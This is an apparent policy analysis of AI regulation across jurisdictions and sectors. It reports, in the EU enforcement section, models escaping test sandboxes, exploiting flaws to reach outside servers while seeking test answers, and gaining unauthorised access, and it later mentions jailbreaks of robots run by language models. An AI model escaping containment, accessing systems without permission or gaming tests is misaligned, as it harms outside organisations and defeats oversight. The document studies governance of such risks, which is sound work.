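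The AI Office's first serious case came from incidents that happened before any product reached a customer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, exploited unknown software flaws and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models were searching for the answers to a security test, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Anthropic then announced that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

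Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The requests cover external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't leave. On 9 October the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting about loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

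Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a summary in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Through a spokesperson, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers these incidents, which is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission can't act.

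The same article keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law. On a literal reading, this does not help the Commission, even though the models attacked real computers, because their escape was accidental and the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that it is unclear how the provision applies to an escape and that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether to update the Act.

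Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory is plausible because some duties on the most advanced models begin before release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one. It also matters whether each model had been released. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, but Faegre Drinker says this of only one of the two. If the other was already on the market, the exclusion would be much harder to invoke for it.

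Exempting research is reasonable because laboratories find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and a company that needed approval for each experiment might run fewer. The exemption makes sense only while the experiment affects nobody outside the laboratory. AI agents have repeatedly taken unsanctioned actions during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 across ten of its own evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A new law could end the exemption as soon as a test affects people who have not agreed to take part, or their systems, whether or not the developer intended it.

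### State laws and federal bills in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's general high-risk category. According to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026), the country relies on sector-specific laws and voluntary guidance. Several states have passed broader laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. All of them must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't approve models.

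SB 53 has little bearing on everyday critical decisions. It defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A model that gave slightly wrong doses in hundreds of hospitals could kill more than 50 people in separate incidents without meeting that definition.

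New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule would have been stricter than California's SB 53, although developers would still have judged the risk themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

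Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 act required reasonable care and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people when automated systems influence important decisions, explaining refusals and offering human review. These rights help people after a bad decision, but they don't keep an unreliable system out of use.

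The federal government has tried to restrain state laws of this kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Companies fairly complain that 50 different regimes would be expensive and confusing. But overriding state laws without a federal replacement would remove the few general duties that exist.

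Two bills from 2025 would go further than any of these laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Companies that deployed anyway would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't require a system to reach a particular score. The Healthy Technology Act would let AI prescribe drugs only with both federal clearance and the state's authorisation, which is much closer to requiring permission for a specific critical decision. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

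The federal government has a rule for its own agencies that resembles the high-risk category. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires them to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and provide human oversight, or stop using it. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, so the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the safeguards apply.

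### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI by area of use, including health care, energy, nuclear facilities, loans, hiring and public services. Operators must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and keep people in charge. A company that isn't sure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm it, but the ministry's answer doesn't establish whether the system is safe. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a large bank, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

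China requires something like permission. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's clearance before they launch. The assessment focuses mainly on prohibited content, including political content, and the measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hospital that used a model internally to plan treatment would therefore be exempt, though medical device law might apply. China has shown that a state can review many models before release, but its review gives little evidence about whether a model can set a drug dose.

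The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Since 2023, its policy has been for existing regulators to apply shared principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own fields. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but has not done so. The AI Security Institute tests leading models with the companies' cooperation and has no power to block a release. Relying on existing regulators leaves each decision to one that knows the field, which is sensible where a strong regulator exists, but nobody has that role for the software a local council buys to rank housing applicants.

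| Place | General law | Status in December 2026 | Permission before critical use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Model rules enforceable; high-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028 | Rarely, as with live facial recognition by police |
| California | SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York | RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No |
| Colorado | Law on automated decisions | Starts January 2027 | No |
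| US federal government | None | Approval bills introduced in 2025 | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force, with a grace period for fines | No |
| China | Measures on generative AI | In force | Before public launch, mainly to check content |
| United Kingdom | None | Existing regulators apply principles | No |

Other countries are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public body that evaluates models lacked the power to act on its findings.

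Where permission exists, it usually comes from older laws about particular products. Sharma and colleagues compared the rules for a robotic arm that reads brain signals to help patients recover movement. The EU, the United States and China all require an outside body to assess such a device before sale, and the requirement comes mainly from medical device law.

### Whether these laws already demand too much

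Many critics think general AI laws are already too heavy. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus gave the EU more time but made changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the delay doesn't relieve companies, because they will face the same demands 16 months later. The EU's legislators partly agree, conceding in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than expected.

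The complaint is partly justified. A manufacturer of a medical robot has to comply with the AI Act, device law and data protection law, and Sharma and colleagues found no single auditing standard that covers all three. The paperwork is also a fixed cost that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If it keeps a small firm's accurate diagnostic tool off the market, regulators won't count the patients who lose out.

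The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that European enforcement against leading developers can survive political pressure. He thinks countries without such developers should concentrate on how organisations use AI. This division of labour is reasonable for critical decisions, because a government can control its own hospitals, courts and benefits offices even if it can't control a foreign laboratory.

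However, the cost of a law is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. The AI Act can require a company to write a long technical file for a CV-sorting tool, yet let the maker of a tool for judges approve its own work. A legislature could reduce the burden and improve safety by cutting duties for the many systems whose errors are easy to correct and requiring outside permission for the few that decide about life, liberty or essential services. Companies would still object to the delay for those few systems, but they would get a definite answer. Under self-assessment, an authority may disagree with the company's judgment years after the system has gone into use.

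## Checking sector rules for gaps: aviation, nuclear power, banking, roads and defence

General AI laws seldom require anyone's permission before an AI system takes a critical decision, but several older regimes do. An airline can't fly an uncertified aircraft, and a power company can't run a reactor without a licence. A legislator might leave AI to the regulators who already know each field, but that works only as far as their rules fit a general-purpose AI model. Rules that don't fit can be impossible to satisfy or too easy to avoid.

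### Aviation

The law in the United States and Europe requires the aviation authority to approve an aircraft's design, including its software, but doesn't prescribe how to write that software. In practice, manufacturers follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept as a way to show compliance. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Manufacturers have to produce more evidence for software at higher levels.

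Most of that evidence comes from tracing. Suppose the designers decide that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones, write code for each, and record the links in both directions. Testers then derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run. If a line never runs, either the tests missed something or somebody wrote code that no requirement called for and that might do something unexpected in flight.

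This method does not work for neural networks, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can identify which of its internal numbers implement a given requirement. Coverage measurements are also useless. Every input passes through all of the network to some degree, so a single test can score 100% without showing how the network will handle the next input. The three engineers work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in easier certification, but the regulators agree with them on this point. According to the FAA's machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

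EASA's answer is "learning assurance", evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network works on data it was not trained on. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by their relationship with the user. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention at the time. EASA proposed its first detailed rules, for levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal must adapt the general rules to each part of aviation. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June explores level 3, including operations where the human user is not present.

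EASA will at first accept only networks that learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before installation, and it will accept none at levels A or B of the software scale. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint machine-learning standard with almost the same limits. Under the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a manufacturer can't use the standard if its hazard assessment puts the function above level C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication has slipped from June 2026 to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its attempts, is due in June 2027.

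The FAA started instead with a product, a small neural network that Collins Aerospace wanted to use to recommend a cruising altitude. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules. They deliberately chose a level D function, where a failure has minor effects and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. The FAA held the network to the usual standard of assurance.

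A general model would fall outside these arrangements because laboratories train such models partly by reinforcement learning. Permitting that method wouldn't be enough to bring it within them. The FAA also expects the data behind a network to cover the whole range of valid inputs, along with measurements of the expected error and of how far a small change in the input alters the output. An engineer can do this for an altitude tool but not for a system that answers whatever the crew types, because nobody can write down all of that system's valid inputs.

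The two authorities also disagree about where the evidence should come from. EASA wants records that trace each version of a model from the raw data to the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. For a general model, EASA's approach would require training records that a laboratory may treat as trade secrets. The FAA's approach avoids this problem but relies much more on testing, which is weak evidence for a system with an open-ended task.

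Other sectors could copy aviation's ceiling at level C. It lets companies gain experience where errors do limited damage and shows where the authority doesn't yet trust the evidence. But it also delays tools that might save lives, such as helicopter systems that find casualties in bad visibility.

### Nuclear power

An American nuclear plant operates under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose regulations limit what the owner may change. Under section 50.59, the owner can make many changes without the NRC's prior approval, but needs it if a change would, for example, more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety analysis.

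This test depends on engineers being able to list the ways equipment can fail. A relay can stick open or closed, for example, and engineers can analyse the consequences of each. A general model that adjusted cooling could fail in ways that nobody had thought to analyse, so an engineer could hardly ever honestly answer "no" to the section 50.59 question. That is useful because the change would then go to the NRC, but the NRC would have the same difficulty anticipating how the model could fail.

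Reactor protection also relies on redundancy. Several channels measure the same conditions, and the reactor shuts down when enough of them signal a shutdown. If every channel ran the same model, one fault could disable them all. Buying models from different companies would reduce this risk less than expected, because the companies train them on much of the same material.

Section 50.54 forbids a reactor's owner to let anyone except a licensed operator manipulate the controls. A model can't get that licence, which requires a medical examination every two years. But the NRC could regard an AI system as equipment, like the automatic systems that already shut reactors down, and then the ban on unlicensed operators might not apply. The drafters never had to decide whether such a system would be an operator or equipment, because until recently no equipment could do an operator's whole job.

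The NRC began studying how its rules apply to AI in June 2023 and finished the report in October 2024. The study set out to find where the agency might need new regulations, guidance or procedures, according to Dennis (2025) in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. Dennis, the data scientist who presented the work, had earlier called the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", as quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC was nevertheless considering more concise requirements for AI. Its website now calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, after an executive order changed the term, and explains that both terms refer to the same technology.

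Flexible rules are adequate for what nuclear plants do with AI today. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that AI tools were offered to almost all of the 94 American reactors in 2026 and accepted at most of them. One of these tools is a virtual assistant for the industry. It can do harm if it finds the wrong maintenance procedure, but a technician has a chance to notice the error.

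The NRC is also making it easier to install digital equipment in reactor safety systems. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed removing wording that plants had read as a bar to digital changes in the reactor protection system and the system that starts emergency safety equipment. The proposal concerns digital upgrades in general. Modern digital equipment may well be safer than ageing analogue parts, but that argument depends on engineers being able to specify how the software behaves. The NRC could keep the benefit and avoid a gap by stating that the guidance does not cover software that learned its behaviour from data.

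### Banking

Bank supervisors can issue binding orders to stop any "unsafe or unsound" practice, but their detailed expectations about models come from non-binding guidance. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. It called for people independent of a model's developers to check the reasoning behind it, monitor it and compare its estimates with what later happened.

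In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing quickly. The most detailed American guidance on models in banking therefore doesn't cover the kind of model a bank would be most likely to use in place of a loan officer.

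The exclusion is easy to defend on technical grounds. SR 11-7 assumed that a model has one output that somebody can compare with an outcome. If a bank predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 6% do, the model is wrong. A general model might read an applicant's tax returns, write a memo about their business and recommend a smaller loan, and the bank could not compare any single figure from that process with a later event. Applying the old procedure to such a system could produce a lot of documentation while teaching the bank little about the system.

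But the bank's general duty to operate safely gives its staff almost no guidance on what to test. Suppose a general model reads irregular invoices and estimates an applicant's income, which then goes into a conventional credit score that the bank has validated thoroughly. If the model misreads the invoices, the bank will wrongly refuse the applicant, and an examiner who looks only at the score will find nothing wrong. A replacement rule should require the bank to validate the entire process leading to the decision and to obtain enough access from its supplier to do so.

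By law, American lenders must also tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and these must be the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a scorecard can calculate which factors lowered the applicant's score most. If it uses a general model instead, it might have only the model's own explanation, which may not be accurate enough to satisfy the law.

European law goes further by classing AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Banks welcomed the delay to the duties for high-risk systems, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Their duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still took effect in August 2026.

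### Roads

Britain wrote its law on self-driving vehicles before they were in general use. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a review of more than three years by the Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform. Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorisation specifies which features may drive the vehicle, where, and in what circumstances.

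A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from most driving offences while the system is in control, and anyone who gives the government false safety information can commit a crime. Legislators in other sectors could borrow this combination because it lets machines make a specific decision, sets a human standard to compare them with, and moves responsibility away from a person who was told not to pay attention.

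One drawback of early legislation is the time it takes. The Law Commissions began their review in 2018, and in 2025 the government was aiming to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Another is that, under a standard based on a good driver, somebody must decide what such a driver would do in thousands of situations, and how to compare a system that avoids ordinary crashes but causes a few strange ones.

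International rules for vehicles have advanced in smaller steps. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, first let cars keep their lane automatically at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of much broader rules on automated driving and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The draft calls for a safety case from manufacturers, an audit of how they manage safety, and monitoring on the road, and it relies less on a fixed list of manoeuvres. The United States is outside the UN approval system, and its manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

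These regimes cope with machine learning better than aviation does, because they assess how the vehicle drives rather than how its code relates to written requirements. They still assume that driving is a separate skill, which becomes doubtful if the software is a general model that also understands language. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) describes how robots controlled by language models inherit the models' vulnerability to "jailbreaking", meaning inputs that get around safety limits. An attacker could design a scene or text that makes the robot act dangerously. Unlike a conventional driving system that misreads a poster, a general model might read the poster correctly and follow its instructions, which would not be an error of perception.

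Control over updates is another weak point. The British Act puts continuing responsibility on the authorised company, which works well if that company builds its own software. But if it rents a general model from a laboratory, the laboratory may change the model or withhold test results the company needs. The Act could require any supplier of a driving model to disclose known failures and give notice of changes, with the same penalties for false information.

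### Defence

The US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, once before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

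The directive applies to weapons, so it does not cover a general model that reads thousands of intelligence reports and suggests whom to attack, even if the officer who approves its suggestions has only a minute for each. It also excludes cyber operations, where general models have already proved capable. And because the directive is the department's own policy, the officials bound by it can rewrite it.

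A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much this leaves unsettled. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude its products from defence contracts.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that AI can assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It regarded the designation as punishment for saying so publicly. The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, that the law already restricts surveillance and the use of force, and that a private company can't have a veto over military operations.

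The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

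Neither ruling establishes who should set limits on military AI. The deciding issue in the California case was the company's right to speak, and in the appeal it was the government's power to protect its supply chain. The government has good reason to worry that a supplier might alter software during an operation that depends on it. A contract could largely address this by giving the military a fixed copy on its own computers, but that would not settle whether the supplier can forbid a use from the start.

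Limits based on reliability differ from limits based on rights, and civil aviation has an arrangement for limits based on reliability. A manufacturer states the speeds and weights at which its aircraft is safe, the authority approves them, and pilots must obey them. Nobody regards these limits as a company's veto over airlines, because a public body has checked them. Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons also concerns reliability, but no independent body is responsible for testing it, so the military has to trust either the company's judgment or its own.

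Surveillance is a question of rights. A company may refuse to sell, but it has no democratic mandate to decide how a state watches its citizens, and a less scrupulous competitor may take the contract. Existing law, which the government cites, is also an incomplete answer because part of it is a directive the government can amend alone. Congress could pass a statute that requires an independent technical assessment of reliability and sets a fixed rule on surveillance. Suppliers and the military would then have less to dispute in each contract.

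### Critical infrastructure without a strong AI rule

Many essential services have no equivalent of aircraft certification for their software. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on guidance for these services, a critical-infrastructure "profile" of its AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 framework is a voluntary method for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, and a profile adapts it to a particular setting. This one is meant to help operators choose precautions and tell suppliers what they need.

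A case from an American emergency call centre suggests why that would be useful. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examined a service that translates text messages sent to 911 in 55 languages for a city of 900,000 people. The software company had given the centre no evaluation data, no human translator checked the output, and the city had no AI policy, although the state did. The system recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. It handled only the standard form of Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages.

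A good profile would have prompted the centre to ask for test results on text written the way local people write. Better questions would probably have exposed these faults before launch, at little cost. But NIST can't make anyone ask them or stop a service whose answers are poor. A regulator or legislature would have to make using the profile a condition of a licence, grant or public contract, and set the level of performance the service must reach.

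| Sector | Legal hook | Assumption that a general model breaks | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Design approval, usually with DO-178C as evidence | Engineers can trace behaviour to written requirements and define the valid inputs | A way to approve open-ended systems, with a ceiling on use until one exists |
| Nuclear power | NRC licence and limits on plant changes | Engineers can list equipment failures, and operators are people | A decision on whether AI counts as equipment or operator, and a test for learned software |
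| Banking | Power to stop unsafe practices, plus non-binding guidance | A model gives an estimate that the bank can compare with outcomes | Validation of the whole decision chain, with access to the supplier's evidence |
| Roads | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 in Britain; UN vehicle regulations | Driving is a separate skill, and the authorised company controls the software | Disclosure and notice of changes by model suppliers, and tests against hostile instructions |
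| Defence | Directive 3000.09 and procurement law | Autonomy is a property of a weapon | Statutory limits on use, and independent assessment of reliability |
| Other critical infrastructure | Often only voluntary guidance, such as NIST's | Operators can judge what they buy | A duty to test before use, with a body able to refuse permission |

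## Choosing who grants permission

In most fields, no official can stop an organisation from letting a general model make critical decisions. A legislature can give that power to existing regulators, a new licensing authority or an industry-run body, or keep it for itself. It can also require no permission and let courts award compensation when something goes wrong. Most of these choices carry a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

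| Arrangement | Powers | Expertise | Speed | Likeliest source of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators with a shared technical office | Permit or refuse each use | Strong on the decision, with help on the model | Months for each use | The industry in each sector |
| Licensing authority for models | Permit or refuse a model | Strong on models, weak on hospitals or grids | One wait per model, which holds up every user | The few laboratories it licenses |
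| Industry-run body under government supervision | Test models, and refuse them if the law makes the test compulsory | Potentially the strongest | Weeks | The laboratories that pay for it |
| Consent from the legislature | Permit one government system by statute | Weak without technical staff | Months or years | Party loyalty and contractors' lobbying |
| Liability alone | Award damages after harm | Expert witnesses in each case | No wait before use, years in court | Lobbying for caps on damages |

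### Existing regulators with a shared technical office

A medicines regulator knows what a dosing error does to a patient, and a bank regulator can recognise reckless lending, but neither is likely to have many staff who can work out why a model gives different answers to the same question. A central office could employ people with that expertise and test widely used models. Each sector regulator could then use the findings to decide whether to permit a particular use.

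Parts of such an office already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test leading models, but sector regulators don't have to act on the results. R Street Institute's *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill* explains that Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act would have NIST write only voluntary guidelines for auditing AI systems.

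Townhall's *Schumer's Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State* (2024) quotes the policy analyst Kristian Stout, who warns that market pressure, government contracts and deferential courts can make even voluntary guidelines compulsory in effect. This worry is reasonable, because a company whose product fails an unofficial standard has nobody to appeal to, but it is a better argument for defining the office's role in statute than for having no office. The statute could make the office's findings advisory, require a regulator to publish its reasons for departing from them, and give applicants a right of appeal.

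A statute would also protect the office from a hostile government. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice Final Report* (2026) considers federal advisory committees as one model for overseeing AI in policing and the courts. These committees make nonbinding recommendations and need periodic renewal. The Justice Department let one of the report's examples, the National Commission on Forensic Science, expire in 2017.

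Where a critical decision has no sector regulator, as with ranking housing applicants, the technical office would have to approve the use itself.

### A licence for the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for licensing. It concerns models capable enough to threaten public safety, and argues that ordinary rules could come too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread beyond anyone's control once somebody steals or publishes it. The paper recommends safety standards, registration with the government and an authority to enforce the standards. In the strictest version, a developer would need a licence to release such a model, and possibly to train one. The paper treats licensing as an option to explore, partly because of the risk of regulatory capture.

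A single licence works well for dangers that are similar for every customer, such as help with building a biological weapon. It is a poor way to approve critical decisions, because the authority would judge the model without seeing the records, software and staff it would work with. Hospitals might also take the licence as evidence that the model can set doses.

Deciding which models need a licence is difficult too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that most laws assume progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies were already finding other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. The warning has held up. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it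 released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 applies only above that figure, so a licensing law with the same threshold would have missed most of those models, including some that advanced the state of the art.

Opposition to licensing has been strong from the start. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework that included licences. R Street Institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* called it the most extreme proposal in Congress. OpenAI's founders took a middle position that year. Their *Governance of superintelligence* asked for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. But AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reported that they opposed licences or audits for anything below superintelligence. That exemption would have covered every product OpenAI then sold.

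### An industry-run body under government supervision

American stockbrokers must join and fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would provide most of the funding, since the body would need to hire excellent researchers and run large tests.

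The plan works in stages:

- The body sets benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and updates them as models improve. Models below the line are exempt.
- Laboratories voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release.
- The body tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, for deception, and for attempts to get around safeguards. It revises the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually writes its own, which laboratories can't see beforehand.
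- Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
- If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

The benchmark threshold improves on counting operations because it measures what a model can do. But a laboratory that wanted to escape review could train a model to do slightly worse on those benchmarks.

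The US government has gone no further than a voluntary review. Under a June 2026 order, it asks companies for up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In July the administration was considering a FINRA-like watchdog (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials circulated a draft order to create one, but it stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

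In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three current or former technology policy specialists, two of whom had advised US agencies on AI, compare industry funding to the way banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry ones, but a board's priorities can still drift as its members' interests change. The specialists propose letting AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the definition of "safe". This division is sensible because equipment can serve every evaluator, while whoever writes the definition largely decides who passes.

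A private board could also face a constitutional problem. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, points to the Appointments Clause, which requires Senate confirmation for senior federal officers. If the board could ban a product from the American market, a court might decide that its members were exercising government power without a proper appointment. In a related case in 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body would be safer legally if it only recommended refusal and a government agency made the order.

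Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. That avoids one kind of capture, but someone must still have the power to keep a system out of use when an auditor finds a serious fault.

The American electricity grid is a closer precedent than finance. An industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote voluntary reliability standards for decades. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made such standards compulsory and put a federal commission in charge of approving them. Hassabis foresees the same move from voluntary to compulsory rules for AI, but Congress acted on electricity only after the blackout.

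### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The proposal, made in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, aims to preserve individual agency and human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement.

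The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N words or word fragments, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next:

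loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^loss

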